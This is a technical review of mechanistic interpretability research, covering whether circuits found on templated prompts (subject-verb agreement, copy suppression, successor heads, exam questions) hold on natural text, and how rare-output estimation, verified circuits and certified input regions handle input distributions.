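Rai and colleagues want researchers to identify which prompts share a mechanism before looking for a circuit. They tried to do this automatically by grouping prompts for which the same connections seemed to matter. The method separated unrelated tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, and in four of the seven, each group's circuit clearly explained one variant and not the other. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai and colleagues had to specify the number of groups within each task, and it is still unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group.

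Franco and colleagues find a circuit for each prompt separately. This avoids averaging over different mechanisms, but a circuit for one sentence doesn't by itself explain how the model handles any other. They therefore group the circuits and choose the most typical one from each group, so they also end up with families of prompts. Their method traces why attention heads attend where they do, but not what causes the signals from MLP layers.

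Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of templates that can express it. They suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. Under this definition, two sentences that a person regards as the same task would count as different tasks if the model used different circuits for them.

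If Chen and colleagues are right, however, even that definition is incomplete, because the same prompt may have many adequate circuits. Researchers would have to fix the search method and its settings before asking whether two prompts share a circuit. Rai's, Franco's and Wu's groups each do this within their own comparisons, but results that depend on the search method are hard to combine across papers.

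A few circuits might cover a great many sentences, even if the number of possible templates is unlimited. Franco and colleagues' 15 wordings produced only two clusters in GPT-2 small, and Wu and colleagues' agreement templates fell into two groups. For sequence completion, a single circuit may be enough. But researchers wrote all of these templates, and the number of circuits could grow with more varied wording.

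## Do circuits found on templates operate on real text?

Researchers wrote all of the wordings in these comparisons, so a circuit could pass every test and still play no part in ordinary text. Tests on natural text need to check whether the circuit performs its task when the task comes up, and how much of the model's prediction it explains overall. A circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" might work everywhere on the web that the choice comes up and still have nothing to do with most of the words the model predicts.

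### An agreement circuit on Wikipedia sentences

The most direct test uses subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the one-billion-parameter model pythia-1b chooses between singular and plural verbs. They searched for the circuit on a single template, a noun followed by a prepositional phrase, as in "The guard near the doctors". Each prompt has a partner in which only the first noun changes number ("The guards near the doctors"). The second noun can be singular or plural, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often be wrong.

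They ended up with one attention head and 18 of the model's 131,000 or so MLP neurons:

1. At the subject, ten neurons respond to plural nouns. They are about as inactive on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns.
2. An attention head in layer 13 carries this signal to the last word of the prompt.
3. There, eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the scores of the verbs. Three favour the verb that agrees with the subject, and five work against it.

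Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and don't regard it as the complete mechanism. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number. The circuit leaves out the first MLP layer, which may be where the model determines whether the noun is plural.

Both scores start from the agreement gap, the log of the ratio between the right verb's probability and the wrong verb's, averaged over prompts. On the template the gap is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

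Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears under mean ablation of the circuit. The gap falls to 0.76, so

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

To measure sufficiency, they copy the circuit's activations from the partner prompt and leave the rest of the model alone. If the circuit carried all the information about number, the gap would reverse to −3.48, as if the model had read the partner prompt. It actually goes to −2.29, so

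sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

After the swap, the model prefers the verb that agrees with the partner's subject by about 10 to 1, even though the prompt still contains the original subject. Unlike a faithfulness test, this test leaves everything outside the circuit running. It therefore shows that the circuit controls the choice of verb, but does not show that it can make that choice alone.

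They then tested the same circuit on other templates and on 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Two of the openings are "The origins of Imagism" and "The tactics employed by the Anzac Mounted Division".

| Prompts | Agreement gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The guard near the doctors" (used to find the circuit) | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
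| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| "The guard near the doctors often" | 3.70 | not given | 42% |
| WikiText | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The circuit does almost as well on the Wikipedia sentences as on the template it was found on. This is good evidence that it works when the same situation arises in real text, at least for sentences like these.

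But the WikiText sentences are less varied than Wikipedia text in general. Yao and colleagues selected sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, and kept subjects that are single tokens in both singular and plural. All 80 sentences begin with "The", and the model's input contains no text before that word, whereas most sentences in an article follow other sentences. Most also have the same structure as the template, a noun followed by a prepositional phrase. The researchers changed past-tense verbs to the present.

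They also had to write the partner sentence in each pair by hand. "The origin of Imagism" reads naturally, but "The families of four" and "The amounts of water in a toilet or sink" are less likely in real text. The model's preference for the agreeing verb is somewhat weaker on the partner sentences, with a gap of 3.75 instead of 4.29. The vocabulary and some long, irregular phrases came from Wikipedia, but the researchers still chose the situation.

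The circuit fails when an adverb comes before the verb. In "The guard near the doctors often", swapping the circuit's activations moves the gap only from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still prefers the verb that agrees with the real subject. The model handles these sentences as well as those without the adverb, so something outside the circuit must account for much of its performance. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the end of the circuit are specific to predictions that come directly after a noun phrase. Their other changes to the template, such as extra adjectives or an opening phrase like "At the office", left sufficiency between 81% and 88%. None of the 80 Wikipedia openings ends in an adverb, so the score of 82% may overstate how well the circuit works on ordinary text, where adverbs before verbs are common.

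The test gives very little evidence of how much of the model's computation the circuit explains. It only compares singular verbs with plural ones, but "The origins of Imagism" could also continue with "in" or a comma. The model must also predict that a verb is likely here, and the test doesn't measure how it does so.

The result also applies only to the fully trained model. After about 2,000 training steps, pythia-1b got 99% of the template pairs right, but two heads in the last layer carried most of the information about number. The head in layer 13 became the most important only later, and final accuracy was 95%. A circuit found at one point in training can therefore stop describing the model later, even if the model's answers stay much the same.

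### Why circuits for agreement templates can have almost no overlap

These results can be consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that circuits for two groups of agreement templates had almost no connections in common in GPT-2 small. A circuit can work on a new sentence even if a fresh search on that sentence would return different connections. Wu and colleagues searched for a new circuit on every prompt and compared the connections they found, while Yao and colleagues kept one set of neurons and checked whether it still controlled the verb. The two papers also used different models.

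Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their main task is to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should write "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and ran an automatic circuit search three times for each in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. Although the circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger, connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

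A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the methods did tell the rules apart. But the near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small could still reflect two mechanisms, because they changed how common the words were and not the sentence structure.

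Sentence structure may well matter here. In some of Wu and colleagues' templates, such as "The teacher from the parents", the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. In others, such as "The teachers that the parent", it has to agree with the last word, because "parent" is the subject of the next verb. The model makes its prediction at that word, so no attention head has to move the noun's number there from an earlier position.

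Yao and colleagues' templates all require the verb to agree with the first noun, and all except "The guard" put other words between the two. "The guard" has the lowest necessity score in the table. Copying the circuit's activations from that template into the longer ones gave a sufficiency of only 53–59%, compared with 72–97% for copying between longer templates. So even in pythia-1b, agreement with an adjacent noun seems to work somewhat differently from agreement across intervening words.

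Wu and colleagues don't say which templates fall into which group, so the idea that the noun's position explains the split is only a guess. It fits one of their examples, in which a patched circuit pushed the verb in the wrong direction. They found the circuit on "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the relevant noun is far from the end, and used it on "The teachers the parent", where the relevant noun is the last word. The circuits found on these two prompts had an overlap of only 0.126.

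Both results can be true if one circuit handles agreement at a distance across many wordings, including Wikipedia's, and other connections handle a noun right before the verb. Ordinary text contains both cases, but all 80 Wikipedia examples have other words between the subject and the verb. Running both tests on the same model would show whether this explanation is correct.

### What a negative name mover does on web pages

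Another approach is to study a single head on ordinary text. The text can then be much more varied, because the researcher doesn't have to find or write sentences that fit a particular task.

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit includes two negative name movers, heads that seem to make the model worse on the templates. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what one of these heads does on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

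The head's behaviour makes more sense on real text. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It requires that the model is already predicting a word, that the word occurs earlier in the text, and that the head attends to that occurrence.

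Part of their evidence comes directly from the weights. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. The figure is 78% for cases of strong attention in real text, so the weights are a fairly good guide to what happens there. Other evidence comes from a sample drawn from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. Copy suppression explained 80% of this sample.

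They compared two ablations on OpenWebText to estimate how much of the head's behaviour they had explained. One replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. The other kept only copy suppression, so the head could use only earlier words that the model rated among the most likely to come next, and could only lower their scores. Measured by KL divergence, the second ablation changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as the first, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect.

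This answers the question of coverage for only one head out of 144. It also describes only what the head does when it is active, because the ablation takes the strength of attention from the real model. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

Wang and colleagues correctly found that the head lowers the score of the name it attends to. But their templated sentences did not show that it does the same to "Adobe" and "Beijing" in web text, or that this usually helps. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the same head lowers the score of the token that came next the first time, which looks like a special mechanism for repeated sequences. McDougall and colleagues compared heads across several models and found that those with a strong effect on one of these two kinds of input tended to have a strong effect on the other. A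 single general behaviour can therefore look like a different specialised one on each set of prompts.

Studying web text also helped explain why removing all three name movers barely changes the logit difference on the templates. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by other heads to the two negative heads. When no name mover is predicting "Mary", these heads have little to suppress, so they stop lowering its score. The backup heads work differently, and their behaviour is less well understood. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, but copy suppression also occurs, more weakly, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

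### A head that counts and writes acronyms

Constructed inputs revealed a smaller part of what successor heads do. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used lists of numbers, days, months and letters to look for heads that turn an item into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The paper counts a head as a successor head if the head does this for more than half of the items. Such heads exist in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

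They then ran the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and checked whether the model's loss went up, which would mean the head had been helping.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total benefit. In one passage, the head helped the model continue "14- and" with "15". About a third came from copying earlier words, predicting an item further along in a sequence, and writing acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The remaining 28.7% fitted none of the researchers' categories.

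The head continues sequences in real text as it does on the lists, but more than 60% of its benefit in real text comes from something else. Tests on the lists couldn't have revealed the acronyms, because the lists contained nothing to abbreviate. The figure for succession may be too high, since Gould and colleagues counted any case in which the right next token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most.

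The 76.9% figure covers every change the copy-suppression head makes to the model's predictions, whether helpful or harmful, while the 38.2% figure covers only cases where the head reduced the loss. The two figures therefore don't show that researchers understand the head exactly twice as well.

Induction heads would be a natural third case, because researchers often identify them on repeated random tokens. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues considered them the most general circuits found in language models, but wrote that researchers had explained them in comparable detail only in toy models. A head that continues repeated random tokens may well do other things in text without repetition, as the successor head does in text without sequences.

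### Tracing any prediction

Researchers can also start with the text and trace whatever the model happens to predict. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do this without templates or patching. They start at the model's final vector for a prediction and work backwards. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum of contributions, and a contribution counts as important if it is close to the sum. The formula is

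proximity = length of the sum − distance between the contribution and the sum

with negative values set to zero. Length and distance add up absolute values across dimensions. Dividing by the total proximity gives each contribution's importance. Here is an example with made-up vectors that add up to (4, 2), which has length 6:

| Contribution | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
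| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| (−1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The method keeps every contribution above a chosen threshold, then repeats the calculation for the vectors those contributions came from. It runs the model only once. On a batch of 50 indirect-object prompts, it took 5 seconds, while ACDC, a search method based on patching, took 8 minutes.

The method gains speed by measuring how closely a contribution resembles the result, without testing what would happen if that contribution were removed. It could therefore overlook a component that mostly works against the others. For example, the last contribution in the table has an importance of zero, but removing it would change the sum to (5, 1).

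On the indirect-object task, the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but they also included several heads outside the published circuit that were active on nearly every prompt. When Ferrando and Voita traced the contrast prompts with three different names and subtracted the result, these extra heads disappeared. This is direct evidence that comparing two similar prompts hides components that the model uses for both. Some heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, those that attend to the previous token, were also important in both kinds of prompt, so they aren't specific to the task.

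The choice of contrast changed the result for the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues used start years ending in "01" as the contrast, but Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original prompts were just as important for these. With years ending in "00", the greater-than heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita argue that "01" still requires a comparison, because "00" would be a wrong answer, and that patching results therefore depend on a subjective choice of template. Some of the difference could also arise because years ending in "00" rarely reach GPT-2 as two tokens.

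Ferrando and Voita's method needs no template, so they also applied it to 1,000 sentences of web text in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Which components were important depended more on the current word than on the next one. Function words such as prepositions had typical routes, so the active components were a good clue to the part of speech. The routes for content words such as nouns and verbs were much more mixed. Some heads were generally important, including those that attend to the previous token and those that join the pieces of a split word, while other components were active mainly on code or multilingual text.

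This comes closer to describing how the model processes text as a whole. But a route can show that a head contributed to the prediction "Mary" without showing whether it helped choose between the two names, predict that a name should come next, or do something more general. Ferrando and Voita had to bring back a contrast prompt to separate these roles.

### Circuits made of features

Roles are easier to tell apart when the parts of a circuit have recognisable meanings. The parts of Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs do, and the graphs don't need a matched prompt, but they describe a substitute model. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, warn that such substitutes often fail to reproduce the original model's activations and may not capture the computation it uses.

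*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) automated the choice of behaviour as well. Its system identifies behaviours without human supervision and finds a circuit of features for each, which has produced thousands of circuits. This avoids the bias towards tasks with neat rules. However, the number of circuits doesn't show what share of the model's predictions they cover. Because no rule defines each behaviour, someone also has to work out what the predictions grouped under it have in common, and there may be no simple answer.

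Marks and colleagues also asked a person to judge which features were irrelevant to a classifier's task. The classifier generalised better after they removed those features, which is evidence that human labels for features can be accurate enough to predict what happens on new inputs.

### Circuits for exam questions

Wu and Barez look for query circuits, which are circuits in the original model that explain its answer to one particular question. Many of their questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to marketing. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections (about 5,000 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) could recover about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question.

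Finding such small circuits was difficult. With EAP-IG, the standard search method, a circuit for an astronomy question needed about 100,000 connections (26% of the total) to do better than a random selection of connections. Even on indirect-object prompts, circuits of 1,000 connections found on a single prompt recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on that prompt, while one circuit found on the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Averaging over many similar prompts cancels some of the noise in the search, but this isn't possible for a question that occurs only once.

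Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked on the original question when the circuit found on the question itself failed. They therefore sample many candidate circuits and keep the best. Trying many candidates on one question can succeed partly by luck, so it would be useful to know how well the chosen circuits work on further paraphrases.

The method also still depends on a contrast. For each question, Wu and Barez make a corrupted version that lacks the key cue, and they use it to supply replacement activations and a baseline score. With indirect-object sentences, it is easy to write a version that gives the model no reason to prefer either name. Exam questions are much less tidy, as three marketing questions show. The model's score here is its probability for the right option minus its average probability for the three wrong ones:

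| | Model, original question | Model, corrupted question | Circuit, original question | Usual faithfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 2, the model does better without the cue meant to help it. On question 3, it still strongly prefers the right option without the cue, perhaps because it favours options in certain positions. On question 1, the two versions differ so little that a modest error in the circuit produces a score above 2.

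To limit such extreme values, Wu and Barez use a score that penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model:

score = 1 − |model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|

with negative values set to zero. Questions 1 and 3 then score 0, and question 2 scores 0.68. The figure of 60% uses this measure. It is more stable, but it still treats the difference between the two versions of a question as the behaviour to explain. For question 3 that difference is 0.43, so even a perfect circuit would leave open why the model prefers the right answer by 0.53 when the cue is missing.

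## How close to real text can a formally specified set of inputs come?

Exam questions and web pages don't come with a formula for how probable each one is. A proof about a model, or an estimate of a very rare failure, needs inputs that a computer can list, enclose in a region or assign exact probabilities to. There are at least four ways to specify such inputs for a language model:

| Inputs | Example | What researchers know exactly | Main cost |
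| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tokens | Random words, weighted by how common they are in English | The probability of every string | The words almost never form sentences |
| A fixed list | 1,280 prompts with an open quotation mark | Every input | The result covers nothing outside the list |
| A region around a real input | A Wikipedia sentence and versions of it with synonyms | The edges of the region | Most points in the region may match no text |
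| Another language model | Whatever that model writes | The probability of every string | The distribution is as hard to analyse as the model under study |

### Words drawn at random

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs so rare that random sampling would almost never produce them. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most likely next token.

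One paper specifies eight input distributions, with strings of 21 to 34 tokens. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of Python tokens ending in a colon, and another of capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". The "english" distribution draws words and punctuation marks according to their frequency in English text. One of its strings contains the words "is invent School not found from".

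In every case, the random tokens are independent, so the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, whatever their order. Under the "english" distribution, a sentence of 20 different words is as probable as each of its 2.4 × 10¹⁸ reorderings, very few of which make sense.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random strings from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs. In that many runs, the model would usually never output the target token, so ordinary sampling would estimate its probability as zero.

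Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws strings from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose that a model writes the target token only after a certain pair of words, and that this pair has a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the new distribution produces the pair 1 time in 10, each hit should count as only a millionth of a hit. In 65,536 samples there would be about 6,554 hits, which gives

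6,554 × 10⁻⁶ / 65,536 ≈ 10⁻⁷

The correction requires the exact probability of each sampled string under both distributions, which is easy to calculate when the tokens are independent.

Wu and Hilton tried two versions. The simpler one raises each token's probability separately, according to how much that token tends to favour the target. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The simpler version did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations.

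They also tested methods that don't search for inputs. The best of these splits the model's final internal vector for each sampled string into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes the two parts are independent. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

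Importance sampling gives a nonzero estimate only if it finds at least one input that causes the event, and for the rarest tokens it often found none. Wu and Hilton give the more extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

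### Which errors matter more?

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate q equals the true probability p. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and many of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which researchers wouldn't know in practice.

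In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced this with a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. They also introduced an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million is about as rare as passing 20 successive tests, each with a 50% pass rate.

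When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the pairing method did better than the new estimator because the pairing method's estimates tend to be too high. So the best method depends on whether a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. The new estimator's advantage came mostly from the rarest events, where the reference values are least reliable. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would turn up only about four times in 4.3 billion strings.

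Both the pairing method and the new estimator need only a sample of the model's internal vectors, not the probability of each string, so in principle they could run on natural text. But both rely on assumptions about vectors outside the sample. Parulekar and Liu fit a smooth curve to each coordinate of the vectors, and on the hexadecimal strings a poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates. On natural text, checking for such errors at a probability of 10⁻⁹ would require running the model on billions of real passages.

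### A fixed list of prompts

A researcher can also do without probabilities and simply list the inputs. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a task in which the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The list has 1,280 prompts, with 640 for each kind of mark. Somani used exact arithmetic to verify four properties of a circuit on this list:

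- **Equivalence:** the circuit prefers the same mark as a simple reference program on every prompt.
- **Invariance:** changing the irrelevant content of a prompt doesn't change the circuit's choice.
- **Necessity:** for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which removing it changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the model's final vector changes by up to 0.01.

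Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check equivalence, but robustness covers infinitely many small changes and requires a calculation. The score for each mark is a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates. Suppose that the weights for the two marks differ by 2, −1 and 3 on three coordinates, and that the right mark is ahead by 0.12. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.01 can reduce the lead by at most

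0.01 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.06

so the choice can't change. In Somani's circuit, the prompt with the smallest safety margin would tolerate changes of about 0.015.

The verified circuit has only three connections. They run from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to one attention head, and from that head to the output. The circuit resembles the quotation-mark circuit that OpenAI found in its weight-sparse model.

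But Somani had to rebuild the model to make the proof possible. Somani started with a model about the size of GPT-2 small, but with simpler attention and a simpler MLP activation function. Somani then removed layer normalisation and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select positions based on the tokens and their locations. Ordinary attention had made the proof too difficult for the solver because it multiplies many unknown quantities together. Finally, Somani trained only what these two heads read and write, with everything else frozen, until the model was right on all 1,280 prompts.

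The rebuilt model still predicts web text almost as well as before, and checking all four properties took 67 seconds. But the proof doesn't show that the original model used this circuit. Even in the rebuilt model, removing both program heads leaves 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because the original network already had another way to do the task. The proof also compares only the two quotation marks, so some other token could score higher than both.

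### Near-perfect circuits

Somani first tried to find an exact circuit without replacing any heads. Each of the three rounds had a new search and a set of prompts that the search hadn't used. A second task was to close a square or curly bracket.

| Prompts used in the search | Fresh prompts | Quotation marks: fresh prompts right | Brackets: fresh prompts right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
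| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quotation-mark circuit had 17 connections and failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit was right on every fresh prompt, but it barely simplified the model because it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads.

A likely reason for the failures is that the search could remove any connection that didn't matter for the prompts it used. If a connection matters for only one prompt in 500, a search on 256 prompts may well discard it. Testing on 256 fresh prompts can also miss rare failures. If a circuit is right on all of them, the 99% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for prompts of that kind is still about 1.8%.

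Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type, so Somani attributes the difference in size to how the trained model happens to spread the two behaviours across its components. A simple rule for a task doesn't guarantee that the model has a small, exact circuit for it.

After the third round, Somani stopped testing on fresh prompts and combined all 768 search prompts with the 512 fresh ones to make the list of 1,280. The final guarantee is exact on that list, but Somani didn't test it on held-out prompts. A solver also found a counterexample outside the list, an artificial input of at most three tokens. The counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the result can't extend to every input with a quotation mark.

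Because the method checks one prompt at a time, the list could contain lines of real code instead. Each line would need a known right answer, and the guarantee would still cover only the lines on the list.

### A region around a real sentence

Researchers can cover inputs that nobody has listed by starting from a real sentence and proving something about every input close to it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) picked a word with many meanings in each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and paraphrased the text before it. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym, a larger one replaced all the content words, and the largest used a language model to rephrase the sentence.

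The paper tested whether two kinds of interpretable stand-in network stay close to the parts of the model they describe. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's internal vector into a small set of active features and then tries to reconstruct the vector from them. A transcoder uses such features to reproduce the output of an MLP layer. Researchers label the features by looking at text that activates them, so a poor stand-in can lead to a misleading explanation.

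For each sentence and layer, the method works as follows:

1. Run the paraphrases through the model and record the layer's vector at the chosen word.
2. For each coordinate, find the lowest and highest values. Together, these ranges form a box that contains all the recorded vectors.
3. Prove that nowhere in the box does any coordinate of the stand-in's output differ from the target by more than δ.
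4. Search for the smallest δ that the proof can establish.

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, δ was typically below 1, but paraphrasing a sentence changed the model's own vectors by similar amounts. The errors were larger in later layers. Ladner and Althoff also found specific points in the boxes with large errors, so the errors weren't just a result of loose proofs.

Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to keep its errors small throughout the box reduced the median bound by about 90%, to around 50, but the bound was still above 800 for a quarter of the test sentences. Of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, only two or three were certain to stay among the strongest 20 everywhere in the box. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its most likely next token 21% of the time.

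All of these proofs concern one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from vectors recorded at that layer, without proving that the earlier layers always produce vectors inside it. To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that each layer maps every vector in its box into the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would worsen the error bounds and could make the next layer's box too small. Even a complete proof would show only that the stand-ins match the model, not that the model's answers are right.

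### Is every point in the region a possible text?

Most points in these boxes probably don't correspond to any text. If two paraphrases produce the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box around them also contains (1, 1) and (0, 0), which neither paraphrase produces. With GPT-2's 768 coordinates, a box has about 10²³¹ corners, far more than the paraphrases anyone could run. The box may also miss some real sentences, because an untested combination of synonyms could produce a vector outside it.

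This matters for one of Ladner and Althoff's main examples, a sentence about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" are about biology. Ladner and Althoff describe an attack that replaces "someone" with "somebody" and removes all four. But they found the vector that removes these features by searching inside the region, so it may not correspond to the sentence with "somebody" or to any other sentence. The example shows that a guarantee for the whole region would fail, but it doesn't establish that this synonym hides the biology features from a person inspecting them.

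*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses much smaller regions. In BERT-tiny, a small language model, the typical radius is 0.001, while the vectors for the two closest tokens in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart. A region of this size therefore contains no text other than the original.

Such regions can still separate components that look alike. The paper tested whether two of Wang and colleagues' duplicate token heads would provably keep attending most to the same token on 60 indirect-object prompts. At a radius of 0.0005, the proof succeeded on every prompt for one head but on only one prompt for the other. At 0.002, it failed on every prompt for both heads. These results measure how stable a head is under tiny changes to its input vectors, but not the effect of changing a word.

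The same paper also builds larger regions that contain five paraphrases of a sentence and mixtures of their vectors. These regions are up to 3,500 times as wide as the small regions around single sentences, and the certificates hold much less often in them. For one of BERT-tiny's heads, the proof that the most-attended token stays the same succeeded in at most 57% of cases, and in none for one set of paraphrases. In the small regions, it succeeded almost every time for both heads in BERT-tiny's first layer.

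It also tests the output of the whole model. With a radius of 0.002, GPT-2's most likely next token stayed ahead of the other leading candidates on 45 of 50 prompts, and ahead of the entire vocabulary on 20. These results are weaker than the proofs about attention in the first layer, because the paper estimates the error from sampled points and doubles that estimate for safety.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a whole circuit stays close to the full model throughout a region of inputs, but only for image models. Their method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then bounds the difference between their outputs. For a network that reads handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits they found by testing sample images stayed within the allowed error everywhere in the region. All the circuits they found with proofs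 did, and these were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13. However, each took about ten minutes to find instead of less than a second.

They can also prove that a circuit works for a range of replacement values in the rest of the network, not only zeros or averages. This addresses the objection that the choice of ablation is arbitrary, although someone still has to choose the range.

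Regions of inputs make more sense for images than for text. If every pixel in a photograph becomes slightly brighter or darker, the result is still an image that a camera could produce, but there is no word halfway between "someone" and "somebody".

### Text from another language model

A language model can provide both realistic text and exact probabilities. It gives a probability for each token after the ones before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start, "dog" 0.002 after "The", and "barked" 0.03 after "The dog", then

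P("The dog barked") = 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁶

Wu and Hilton propose using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution, and adapting some of their methods to it, but they didn't try this. Unlike the "english" distribution, a generative model can make "The dog barked" far more probable than "barked dog The".

Ordinary sampling would be easy, because the second model can generate as many inputs as the researcher wants. Importance sampling would be harder. When tokens are independent, changing one affects only its own factor in the string's probability, but with a language model it also affects the probability of every later token. To compare all possible replacements for one token, a researcher would have to rescore the rest of the string about 48,000 times, once for each token in the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models. The simpler of their two importance-sampling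 methods wouldn't work without major changes, because its definition requires independent tokens.

Proofs would be harder still. The max-of-K proof could find the probability of each case by counting lists, because every list was equally likely. If a language model supplies the probabilities, the proof requires understanding two large networks, since it has to establish both how often each case occurs in that model's text and what the model under study does with it.

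A simpler generator, such as a table of how often each word follows each other word, also gives every string an exact probability. It would produce more plausible phrases than choosing each word independently, but it could not make a verb agree with a subject several words back, so it would be a poor test of many of the circuits researchers have studied.

Even a very good generator doesn't exactly match the distribution of natural text. If each token in a 500-token passage is on average 1% more probable in real text than under the generator, the passage is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 times as probable in real text. If such differences were common, a proved error rate of 1% on generated text would guarantee nothing about the error rate on real text.

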